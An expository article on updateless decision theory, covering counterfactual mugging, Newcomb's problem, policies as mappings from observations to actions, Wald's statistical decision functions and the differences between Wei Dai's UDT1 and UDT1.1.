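# Updateless decision theory: policies, matching choices and the reasoning behind them

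## Why a plan made in advance can differ from a choice made after observing

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that dates from 2009. An agent that follows it works out which plan for every situation it might meet looked best before it learned anything, then carries out the part of that plan that fits its actual situation. This usually leads to the same action as choosing whatever looks best given what the agent has just learned. UDT exists because of the cases where the two methods lead to different actions. The best known of these is a bet on a coin flip that the agent has already lost.

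### Probabilities, utilities and the moment of judging

Decision theorists usually score an action by its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one. An outcome's utility measures how much the agent wants it. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, a bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. The examples below all use this simplification, but the main puzzle would remain on a more realistic scale as long as winning $10,000 would raise the agent's utility by more than losing $100 would lower it.

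An *observation* here means everything an agent has to go on when it chooses, including its memories. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking an observation into account, and *updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent observed. If someone draws a card face down from a full pack, they give it a probability of 1/52 of being the ace of spades. If an honest friend peeks and says it is an ace, the probability rises to 1/4, because forty-eight cards have been ruled out and the four aces are equally likely. The dispute behind UDT is over whether an agent should then choose by the updated probabilities alone, ignoring the possibilities that the observation ruled out. Updating as a way of forming beliefs is not in dispute.

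A *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might have, as in "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it at home". One can judge a policy or an action *ex ante*, using the prior probabilities from before the observation, or *ex post*, using the probabilities updated on it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the ex ante viewpoint in terms of what the agent would have wanted to commit to before it found itself in the problem. That earlier time may be hypothetical, so the agent need never have had a chance to plan.

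A familiar reason people abandon plans is that their preferences change. In the version of the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens and then sail home. He foresees that he will want to stay once he hears them, so he has himself tied to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a more ordinary example, in which a worker means to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence first. The small reward becomes more attractive as it gets closer, until the worker prefers it to the larger, later one. This kind of conflict is called *dynamic inconsistency*, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* defines as a disagreement between an earlier self and a later self about what the later self should do.

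Ulysses and the saver both change what they want. But an agent can also reverse its plan just because it has learned something, even if it wants the same thing throughout and reasons without error.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent holds fixed whatever its action cannot influence and picks the action with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. It uses probabilities conditional on the action, so an action gets credit for any good outcome it is evidence of, even if it does not cause that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as the difference between an action's efficacy and its auspiciousness.

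The standard case for distinguishing causal decision theory (CDT) from evidential decision theory (EDT) is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box or both. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in them and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the $1,000,000. This is also the best policy ex ante, in the evidential sense of the term that Cooper and colleagues adopt.

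So a follower of CDT already departs from the advance plan in Newcomb's problem, while a follower of EDT sticks to it. For a follower of EDT to depart from the plan too, it has to receive some bad news before it chooses.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described such a problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an imaginary being who predicts people's decisions and never lies, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin landed tails. Because of this result, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails.

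| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the agent sees the coin, the expected value of planning to pay is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the expected value of planning to refuse is zero. Once the agent has seen tails, the probability of heads is zero, so paying would lose $100 and gain nothing. An agent that updates and then maximises expected utility therefore refuses to pay.

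Nesov set up the problem to rule out other reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it has no chance to sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses Omega, which would have made paying the cheaper choice. The offer also comes only once. If Omega kept coming back, paying now might improve the agent's chance of getting $10,000 in the next round, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* suggests that even CDT would then seem to favour paying. Nesov also asks the reader to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe, so that the payer cannot take comfort in another version of itself collecting the prize.

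The problem does not, however, require Omega to predict perfectly, so it can't be dismissed on the ground that nobody could. Suppose that being a payer rather than a refuser raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by *d*. Paying is then the better policy in advance whenever 0.5 × $10,000 × *d* exceeds 0.5 × $100, or *d* is more than 0.01. A judge of character who is right about 51% of payers and 51% of refusers would give a *d* of 0.02, which is enough to make paying the better policy.

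### Why followers of both theories refuse

Paying cannot change how the coin landed or cause Omega to give a prize it has already decided not to give, so an agent that follows CDT regards paying as losing $100 for nothing.

The evidential case is more surprising, because the same agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. There, the agent does not know what the opaque box contains, so its action can be evidence about the contents. Here, it knows that the coin landed tails and that it will receive nothing. Paying would be strong evidence about what Omega would have done after heads, but an agent that has updated gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 adds nothing to the expected value of paying.

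The same agents answer differently if they are asked before the coin toss. An agent that follows EDT then commits to paying, because it regards its decision as closely correlated with Omega's prediction. According to the LessWrong entry on updateless decision theory, the usual set-up assumes this correlation, but EDT does not guarantee it.

Whether a follower of CDT agrees in advance depends on when it gets the chance. Suppose Omega makes its predictions by scanning the agent and running a copy of it. If the agent can commit itself before the scan, it agrees, because the copy will inherit the commitment and committing therefore causes the favourable prediction. If its chance comes after the scan but before the coin is revealed, it refuses, just as it does after seeing tails, because it can no longer influence the copy. Cooper and colleagues describe an extreme version for Newcomb's problem,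 in which the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, so CDT does not favour one box at any point in the agent's life. The common claim that a follower of CDT "would have agreed beforehand" is therefore true only of a time before Omega gathers the information it uses to predict.

With that qualification, both theories are dynamically inconsistent, but it is disputed whether this counts against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply that defenders of CDT give to Newcomb's problem, which is that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still irrational to take one box when the time comes. They can likewise argue here that a wise agent would make itself disposed to pay if it had the chance, but that an agent that never had the chance and now sees tails should keep its $100. A commenter on Nesov's post asked more bluntly why anyone would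 choose by an old prior when they have a better-informed set of probabilities.

Another commenter argued for paying by considering what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. If Omega then told you that it would have given you $10,000 but had predicted that you would refuse to pay after tails, you would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. The commenter concluded that if you want to be that sort of person, you should pay when the coin lands tails.

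The causalist position is coherent but has an odd consequence. A follower of CDT who heard about Omega early enough would pay any amount below $4,950 to stop its later self from doing what it regards as rational. The LessWrong contributors, who have artificial agents in mind, worry that a system in this position has a reason to modify itself, which they consider inherently risky.

Which policy is best in advance depends on the agent's prior. One of Nesov's readers invented a rival being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only when *p* is below about 0.33, so an agent that expects mostly No-megas does better by refusing.

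In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that involves no magical beings but that they treat as equivalent. Alice receives a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob has his own incentive to give an honest estimate, and he is good at reasoning about Alice.

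If Alice sees that her card is low and shows it, Bob's estimate that it is high drops to zero and she loses nothing, the best possible result. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer a high card whenever she keeps quiet, and she then loses a full dollar. Bob's inference plays the role of Omega's prediction here, and it only requires him to play well. Showing low cards costs Alice 50 cents on average, while never showing leaves Bob's estimate at one half and costs her 25 cents every time. Before the deal, she therefore wants to be someone who keeps quiet, but after seeing a low card she wants to show it.

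### Where UDT came from

Nesov's problem was circulating by March 2009, and a commenter on his post traced the idea to earlier work by a philosopher named Korff, which Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007. By August 2009 Wei Dai had posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the same forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had been talking about his own "timeless decision theory" but had not published it. Dai had little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, and tried to put together a theory from ideas in the forum's discussions and some of his own. The LessWrong contributors describe the result as something like a guess at what Yudkowsky had in mind.

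Counterfactual mugging was Dai's first worked example, though in his version Omega asks for the money after heads. He pointed out that his procedure contains no explicit updating, so the agent doesn't set the probability of the other result to zero. It ignores a possibility only if its choice makes no difference there. In this problem, its choice makes a $10,000 difference in the case where the coin lands the other way, so it pays. The theory got its name later. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that it is called updateless because such agents pick a policy before they update on their observations. Demski and Garrabrant put the advice more simply, as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do.

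But an agent can pay Omega without following Dai's theory. Suppose four agents each hear "tails" and hand over $100. The first compared policies by its prior and selected the policy of paying. The second pays because it promised long ago to do so in such a case and keeps its promises. The third updates as any follower of CDT would, but suspects that it may be the copy inside Omega's simulation, in which case its payment earns the $10,000. The fourth does no reasoning and simply looks up Omega's request in a stored table, where the entry is "pay". An observer who saw only the payments could not tell which of the agents is updateless.

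## What a policy is and what it leaves out

The four agents who hand Omega $100 all take the same action on hearing "tails". A policy also covers the other observations an agent might have. Formally, it is a function π: *O* → *A* that assigns exactly one action from the set *A* of available actions to each observation in the set *O* of possible observations. A policy leaves out why the agent has it and what calculation produced it.

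### Counting policies

Suppose someone checks whether the sky is grey or clear before leaving home, then either takes an umbrella or leaves it. With two observations and two actions, there are four policies.

| Policy | Grey sky | Clear sky |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | take | take |
| Take it only under a grey sky | take | leave |
| Take it only under a clear sky | leave | take |
| Never take it | leave | leave |

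The third policy is silly, but it is still a policy. A policy can pair each observation with any action, regardless of how it pairs the others, so there are |*A*|^|*O*| policies. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent has a choice only after tails, so there is one observation and two policies, paying and refusing.

The number of possible policies grows very quickly as decisions depend on more facts. *Policies*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, counts eight policies for someone who hears one of three weather forecasts and then decides whether to take an umbrella. In its larger example, an agent may receive a report of a fire, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call for help. The decision to check depends only on whether there was a report, so there are four ways to make it. The decision to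 call depends on whether there was a report, whether the agent checked and whether it saw smoke. These three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, which gives 2⁸ = 256 ways to decide about calling and 4 × 256 = 1,024 policies in all. With six yes-or-no facts, a single yes-or-no decision would have 2⁶⁴ possible policies, or about 18 billion billion.

### Randomised policies and histories

A policy can also assign probabilities to actions, as in "under a grey sky, take the umbrella with probability 0.8". In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) describes using a chance mechanism to pick the action, with the probabilities that the policy gives for that observation. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action has probability 1 for each observation. The umbrella problem has four deterministic policies but infinitely many randomised ones.

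An agent can be unsure what it will do even if its policy involves no randomness. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes this point about rules for acting on data, which are deterministic once the data are in but random before then. Someone who takes an umbrella only when the sky is grey doesn't know tonight whether they will carry it tomorrow, because they don't know whether the sky will be grey.

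An agent can randomise by picking a complete deterministic policy at random at the start, or by picking an action at random each time it has to choose. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, in finite games, either method can reproduce the outcome probabilities of the other, provided the player never forgets what it did or knew. To see why forgetting matters, suppose an agent turns left or right twice and forgets its first turn before making the second. Its two turns always match if it tosses one coin in advance to choose between "left both times" and "right both times", but they match only half the time if it tosses a fresh coin at each turn.

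Agents that choose repeatedly need a policy that takes the past into account. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) defines a history as the sequence of observations and actions so far, *o*₀*a*₁*o*₁…*a*ₜ*o*ₜ. A policy is then a function π: *H* → Δ*A*, where *H* is the set of all histories and Δ*A* is the set of probability distributions over actions. This is the same definition as before, with the whole history as the observation.

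Over two days, the umbrella problem has two possible histories at the first choice and eight at the second, because the record then contains the first sky, the first action and the second sky. A deterministic policy assigns one of two actions to each of these ten histories, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies. A third day adds 32 histories and raises the number of policies to 2⁴², about 4.4 trillion.

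### Strategies and statistical decision functions

Game theorists call a policy a *strategy*. A chess player's strategy in this sense is a plan with a move for every position that might come up, so one opening move belongs to an enormous number of strategies. In a card game where players can't see each other's hands, a strategy has to give the same move in all situations the player can't tell apart.

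Statisticians have a version considerably older than UDT. Abraham Wald began developing it in 1939 under the name *statistical decision function*. According to Manski's *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (2019), Wald's concept includes every possible mapping from data to decisions, and Wald proposed judging each mapping as a procedure that someone chooses before seeing the data. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Decision function* also requires the mapping to be measurable, which matters when the possible data form a continuum and one wants to compute an average loss.

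One of Wald's examples is an inspector who tests a sample of units from a factory's output and then accepts or rejects the whole lot. The inspector's decision function specifies in advance what to do for each possible set of test results. In the general form of the theory, it also specifies when to stop testing and which units to test next. Wald treated these functions as the experimenter's strategies in a two-person game against Nature, though he admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to do badly.

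The idea of choosing a whole policy in advance predates UDT, but Wald's problems include nothing like Omega. The inspector's loss depends on the true state of the lot, the cost of testing and the decision the inspector actually makes, whereas Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

### What counts as an observation

The set of policies depends on how finely one divides the observations. Suppose Wald's inspector tests three units and writes down each result in order. There are eight possible records, and so 2⁸ = 256 policies for accepting or rejecting the lot. If the inspector writes down only the number of defective units, there are four possible records and 2⁴ = 16 policies. One of the 240 missing policies is "reject the lot if the first unit is defective, and otherwise accept it". An inspector who has only the total can't follow that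 policy, because a total of one defective unit doesn't show which unit it was.

Dai divided situations as finely as the agent can distinguish them. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent's program has access to its own source code and receives an input *X* that represents all of its memories and sensory data. If the agent can detect or remember any difference between two situations, its policy can treat them differently.

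Most agents can't keep that much. *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a LessWrong post, divides an agent into a rule for how its internal state changes with new input and a rule for what it does in each state. The agent could store every observation, but the number of possible states would then grow exponentially with time. The post instead recommends storing only the agent's updated probabilities for the present state of the world, arguing that nothing else in the record is informative about that state. Similarly, if the inspector draws the units at random, the order of the results adds nothing to what the total shows about the lot.

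This saves memory but rules out some policies, since two histories that lead to the same probabilities must now lead to the same action. Losing those policies does no harm if the consequences depend only on the state of the world and the action. But a predictor could pay inspectors for having the policy of rejecting a lot if the first unit is defective and accepting it otherwise. An inspector who kept only totals could not follow that policy, and so could not earn the money.

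Nesov doubted that a mapping from inputs to outputs could represent a strategy when an agent interacts repeatedly with its environment. In a LessWrong discussion with Tyrrell McAllister, he pointed out that the environment can prepare its next input in response to the agent's last output. A single input-output pair does not capture this back-and-forth, so Nesov preferred to treat a strategy as a program. McAllister suggested that a large collection of lookup tables would be enough, and asked what could determine an algorithm's output apart from its source code and the input it remembers.

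The disagreement was over what "input" means. In UDT, the input contains the agent's entire memory as well as its current perceptions, and this is also true of UDT1.1, the later version that compares whole mappings. The input in the second round therefore includes what happened in the first, and the agent can apply one mapping repeatedly, as it does with Armstrong's histories. Nesov accepted that this works, but was not sure it still made sense to separate the inputs from the strategy if inputs could be anything.

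McAllister then objected that the broad definition may allow infinitely many mappings, because an agent can't put a limit on how much it will one day remember, and a program that scored them one by one would never finish. Nesov answered that the description of such a search defines which decision is best but doesn't specify how to compute it.

### Entries that an agent never uses

A policy assigns actions even to observations that the agent will never have, sometimes because the agent's own choices rule them out. Someone who always takes an umbrella on the first day will never have the history "grey sky, left the umbrella, clear sky", but their two-day policy still contains an action for it. Any deterministic policy for the two days has four such entries out of ten, because half of the eight second-day histories include a first-day action that the policy would never produce. Those four entries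 can be filled in 2⁴ = 16 ways without changing the agent's behaviour in any weather, so the 1,024 policies amount to only 64 different patterns of behaviour.

The same thing happens in the textbook's fire example. Under the policy "never check for smoke, and call only if there is a report", the agent never uses its entry for having checked and seen smoke. Wald's definition also requires a value for every possible sequence of tests, even those the function never orders. If an inspector's rule is to test the first nine units and then decide, the function must still include a response to having tested only the twentieth.

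Other entries go unused because the agent never makes the observation they cover. Two people who never meet Omega can behave alike all their lives even though one would have paid and the other would have refused, so a record of their behaviour would not show that their policies differ.

In counterfactual mugging, a policy's entry for an observation the agent never receives can be worth $10,000. If the coin lands heads, a payer and a refuser take the same actions, since neither has to respond to "tails", but an Omega that predicts correctly gives the prize only to the payer. An entry makes no difference to a policy's expected utility only if the observation has probability zero and nothing else in the problem depends on how the agent would respond to it. Several policies can then tie for best even though their entries for that observation differ.

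### The policy and the program that computes it

An agent's policy is also distinct from the program that produces its actions. The two Python programs below have the same policy for the umbrella problem. In the first, carrying an umbrella reduces utility by 1 unit, and getting caught in the rain without one reduces it by 5.

```python
RAIN = {"grey": 0.7, "clear": 0.1}    # chance of rain

def search(sky):
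    cost = {"take": 1, "leave": 5 * RAIN[sky]}
    return min(cost, key=cost.get)

TABLE = {"grey": "take", "clear": "leave"}

def look_up(sky):
    return TABLE[sky]
```

Under a grey sky, `search` compares a cost of 1 for taking the umbrella with an expected cost of 3.5 for leaving it, and returns "take". Under a clear sky the expected cost of leaving it falls to 0.5, so it returns "leave". The other program, `look_up`, returns the same answers without using costs or probabilities.

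The difference shows up if someone edits the programs. Raising the chance of rain under a clear sky to 0.3 makes `search` return "take" there, because leaving the umbrella now has an expected loss of 1.5. The same edit doesn't affect `look_up`, whose answer changes only if someone rewrites the table. But the edited `search` is a new program with a new policy. The original policy, which both programs shared, doesn't show how each would respond to the edit.

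Manski makes a similar distinction within Wald's theory. A statistical decision function may involve drawing a conclusion about the world from the data and then acting on it, but it need not. Quite different calculations can also produce nearly the same function. For example, one way to choose between medical treatments after a trial is to minimise the largest expected shortfall from the better treatment across every possible state of the world, which is generally complex to compute exactly. Another is to pick the treatment with the higher average outcome in the trial. This is easy, and Manski reports that it approximates the first rule well in common trial designs.

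For a finite set of observations, anyone can turn a deterministic program into a lookup table by running it on each observation and recording the result. For a randomised policy, the table lists probabilities, and the agent uses a random number generator to choose an action. So in a finite problem, an agent that only consults a table can follow any policy that a calculating agent can, though this doesn't settle whether the first agent is reasoning. For repeated choices, the table needs an entry for every possible sequence of observations, and the agent's program adds each new observation to the sequence before looking it up.

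The full table for a policy can be too large to store. According to lecture slides from Drake University, a full table for chess would need 10¹⁵⁰ entries or more, yet programs that calculate their moves run on ordinary computers. With infinitely many possible observations, a complete table would never end, but a short program such as "Take the umbrella on even-numbered days" may still cover them all.

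Dai's theory depends on different programs being able to share a policy. In his 2009 post, Dai considers a subroutine S′ that differs from the agent's program S but returns the same output as S for every input. By choosing what S returns, the agent also determines what S′ returns, wherever S′ runs.

In the comments on that post, Dai also used a lookup table to say what an agent should do. He had imagined two people each designing an AI. The AIs first face problems such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, then play each other once in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither can see the other's source code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Dai thought the designers would want their AIs to defect, but he disliked the idea of writing that into the program as a special exception.

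Dai suggested the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". With unlimited time and computing power, the creator could write a giant table listing the best output for every possible input. When the AI receives an input, it works out what the creator would have entered for it and returns that output. Dai described the table as an ideal that an actual program would approximate, so the AI would not have to store it. He said this rule solves counterfactual mugging, because a creator writing the program before the scenario begins would want the AI to pay.

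One reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. Another objected that human creators run brains rather than decision theories. Dai replied that the AI could approximate its creator by considering various possible decision theories, priors and utility functions. He added that he was exploring the idea and did not claim it was a good way to design an AI.

Another commenter asked what would happen if the creator followed CDT and Omega had made its prediction before the creator started writing the program. Such a creator would enter "give $0" in the table, as would any follower of CDT who could commit only after the prediction. Dai agreed that the AI would then refuse to pay.

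## How updateless decision theory selects a policy

Dai's imagined table lists the best output for every input. The theory in his 2009 post, which he later called UDT1, is a way to calculate those outputs. He then replaced it with UDT1.1, which compares whole policies. In *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister restates both versions in a common notation.

### UDT1: choosing an output for one input

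The designer of a UDT1 agent begins with a list of programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, whose behaviour the agent cares about. Each program models a world, and it may contain copies or simulations of the agent. A program's *execution history* is the full record of what happens when it runs. The designer then specifies:

- the inputs *X* that the agent might receive and the outputs *Y* that it might return;
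- the possible combinations of execution histories, where each combination *E* contains one history for every program;
- a utility *U*(*E*) for each combination;
- a function *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*), which Dai calls the agent's *mathematical intuition*.

*M* gives the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the agent's algorithm were to return *Y* on receiving *X*. For any given *X* and *Y*, these probabilities add up to 1 across all the combinations. On receiving *X*, the agent computes for every possible output

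EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over every *E*. It then returns the *Y* with the highest total.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega predicts perfectly and a single program contains the whole game, including the coin toss. If the algorithm returns "pay" on receiving "tails", *M* assigns probability 0.5 to the history in which the agent wins the prize and 0.5 to the history in which it pays. The output "pay" therefore has an expected value of $4,950, the same as the policy of paying had before the coin toss.

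An agent that updates would delete the heads history before adding up the scores, but UDT1 keeps it. The input appears in *M* only within the supposition "if the algorithm were to return *Y* on receiving *X*", where it identifies which response the agent is evaluating. The agent never uses the input as evidence of how the coin landed.

The designer could also have written two programs, one in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails, which *Towards a New Decision Theory* allows. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, a probability for each program and a utility for each of its histories are enough to represent them. Each program has a probability of 0.5, and hearing "tails" doesn't change this, so paying still scores $4,950. The agent's prior is then in the probabilities of the programs, whereas in the single-program version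 it is in *M*.

### The $10 or $20 problem

Dai had assumed that an agent that picked the best output for each input would follow the best policy, because it would take into account that its other instances reason as it does. He then found an apparent counterexample. In a simple problem of this kind, an experimenter tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and asks it to pick $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have picked if the coin had landed the other way. If the two picks match, the agent gets the amount it picked. Otherwise it gets nothing.

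| Pick after heads | Pick after tails | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

The last policy is the best, but a UDT1 agent never compares these four rows. After seeing heads, it compares picking $10 with picking $20, and to do this it needs a probability for what it would have picked after tails. Suppose it believes it would have picked $20 after tails with probability *q*, whatever it picks now. Picking $20 is then worth 20*q* and picking $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*). The agent picks $10 when 10(1 − *q*) is greater than 20*q*, which happens when *q* is below 1/3.

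If the agent has the same belief about heads when it sees tails, it picks $10 there too. It gets $10 when it could have had $20, but neither instance can find a mistake by checking its own pick, because switching to $20 alone would reduce the payment to zero. Game theorists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The result is odd because the two instances want exactly the same thing.

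The problem comes from treating the two picks as independent. Let *a* be the probability that the other instance picks $20 if this one does, and *b* the probability that the other picks $10 if this one does. The agent takes $20 when 20*a* is greater than 10*b*. An agent that is certain the picks match has *a* = *b* = 1, so UDT1 gives the right answer, $20.

Some choice of *M* therefore solves the problem, but this is a weak defense of UDT1, since a designer who already knows the right answer can always choose an *M* that leads to it. The designer also can't simply tell the agent to expect its instances to act alike. Suppose the agent picks A or B, and gets $10 only if its picks after heads and after tails differ. If it is certain that the picks match, it gives both outputs a score of zero. If it then breaks the tie the same way each time, it gets nothing, though it could have had $10 by picking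 A after heads and B after tails.

### UDT1.1: choosing the whole mapping

Dai's repair was to make the agent evaluate complete mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the designer of a UDT1.1 agent also supplies a set of mappings *f* that the agent might, for all it knows, be following. *M* now takes a mapping in place of an input and an output, so *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the agent were to follow *f*. The agent computes

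EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

for each mapping and finds the best one, *f*\*. Only then does it use its input *X*, to look up *f*\*(*X*).

In the coin problem, UDT1.1 scores all four rows of the table and selects "$20 after heads, $20 after tails". It needs no value for *q*, because each mapping already specifies both picks. In the version that rewards different picks, two mappings tie for best. The search for *f*\* doesn't use the input, so a deterministic program breaks the tie the same way after heads as after tails, and its two picks differ.

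As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers *f*\* never has to calculate expected utilities again. From then on it behaves just like an agent with a stored table, although it filled in the table itself.

The two versions agree in counterfactual mugging, where "tails" is the only input that calls for a choice.

### What policy selection gains

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein treat policy selection as the first of two ideas behind UDT. The second is that the agent should regard its choice as fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. They trace policy selection back to Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing between policies, and mention that Meacham proposed a procedure like Dai's in 2010.

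One example is a blackmail attempt. A researcher has read the source code of an AI that trades on the stock market, and has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the AI can stop it. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

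If the AI follows CDT and sees that the virus is out, it pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this from the AI's source code, and so releases the virus. An AI that selects a policy in advance compares "pay if the virus is released" with "refuse if the virus is released". With a perfect predictor, paying costs $100 million, while refusing costs nothing because the researcher never releases the virus.

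The predictor doesn't have to be perfect here either. Suppose the researcher releases the virus with probability *s* if the AI would pay and with probability *r* if it would refuse. Paying then costs 100*s* million dollars on average and refusing costs 150*r* million, so refusing is better whenever *r* is less than two thirds of *s*.

Soares and Fallenstein also give a general argument. An agent that selects policies can always choose to act as an updating agent would, because that behaviour is itself an available policy. The reverse is not true, so they conclude that selecting a policy does better wherever the two methods disagree. This holds if one judges both methods ex ante, with the same prior and the same *M*. But if the researcher mistakenly releases the virus against an AI that refuses, that AI loses $50 million more than one that gives in. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade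 someone who thinks an agent should care only about possibilities that are still open.

Soares and Fallenstein admit that it may seem strange for the agent not to condition on its own observation. They suggest thinking of the agent as acting as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. But a UDT agent can be certain that the virus is real and still refuse, because its calculation doesn't use that certainty.

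### Two changes, both of them necessary

Unlike an ordinary updating agent, UDT1.1 evaluates policies instead of actions and uses probabilities that are not conditional on the observation. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed to act.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. In a *mechanised* causal graph, every variable also has a separate node for the mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's *decision rule*, which is the same as its policy if the agent makes only one decision. A predictor who has studied the agent can then respond to the rule before the agent decides.

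Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. The agent may see the second box full or empty, and can take one box or both in each case, so it has four possible rules. The expected value of each rule, calculated before the agent sees the boxes, is as follows.

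| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only the second box | Take only the second box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the second box | $10,010 |

Agents that follow CDT or EDT take both boxes whatever they see, so they can expect $11,000. Once they see the money, taking both boxes gives them $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An EDT agent can already see what the box contains, so its action is no longer evidence about the contents.

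Suppose the agent chooses a decision rule but still conditions on seeing the full box. The rule affects the predictor, but the agent already knows what the predictor did. Any rule that takes both boxes when the second is full scores $1,001,000, and any rule that takes only the second scores $1,000,000. The agent therefore takes both, as it would when choosing an action. MacDermott and colleagues say it is difficult even to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule this way differs from choosing an action, so they prefer to call the idea "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection".

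Now suppose the agent ignores what it saw but still chooses an action rather than a policy. If it reasons causally, it treats the action as having no influence on the prediction. Whatever probability *p* it gives to the box being full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so this agent also takes both boxes. To account for the advantage of taking only the second box when that box is full, the agent must both ignore what it saw and choose a policy by comparing the values in the table.

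An agent that ignores its observation and chooses a bare action also goes wrong in more ordinary cases, such as the umbrella problem with the same costs and chances of rain as before. If grey and clear skies are equally likely, the overall chance of rain is 0.4, and leaving the umbrella at home has an expected cost of 2. An agent that ignored the sky would therefore take the umbrella every day, at a cost of 1. The rule "take it only under a grey sky" costs 0.75 on average. An updateless agent can follow that rule because it ignores the sky only when comparing rules, then uses the sky to apply the rule it selected.

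UDT1 falls between these cases. It evaluates a response to the particular input, so it handles the umbrella correctly, but it doesn't condition on that input. It has trouble with the $10 and $20 picks because it chooses one entry of the rule at a time.

Decision rules also help make such problems well defined. Suppose the predictor claims to foresee what the agent will actually do, and fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. An agent could adopt the rule "take only the second box if it is empty, and both if it is full", and the predictor would be wrong every time. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction by having the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to a full box. Any rule the agent follows determines that response before the agent sees anything.

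Making both changes still doesn't settle how an agent's policy is connected to the rest of the world. In a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with identical source code, an updateless version of CDT defects and an updateless version of EDT cooperates. Neither agent observes anything relevant before choosing, so being updateless makes no difference here. They disagree only about whether one player's policy is evidence about the other's.

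### Policies as evidence in a sequence of choices

An agent can also consider its whole future policy and still update on everything it has seen. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe such an agent in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They consider agents that alternate between acting and observing in a world whose hidden state may influence both their observations and their actions. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to this setting.

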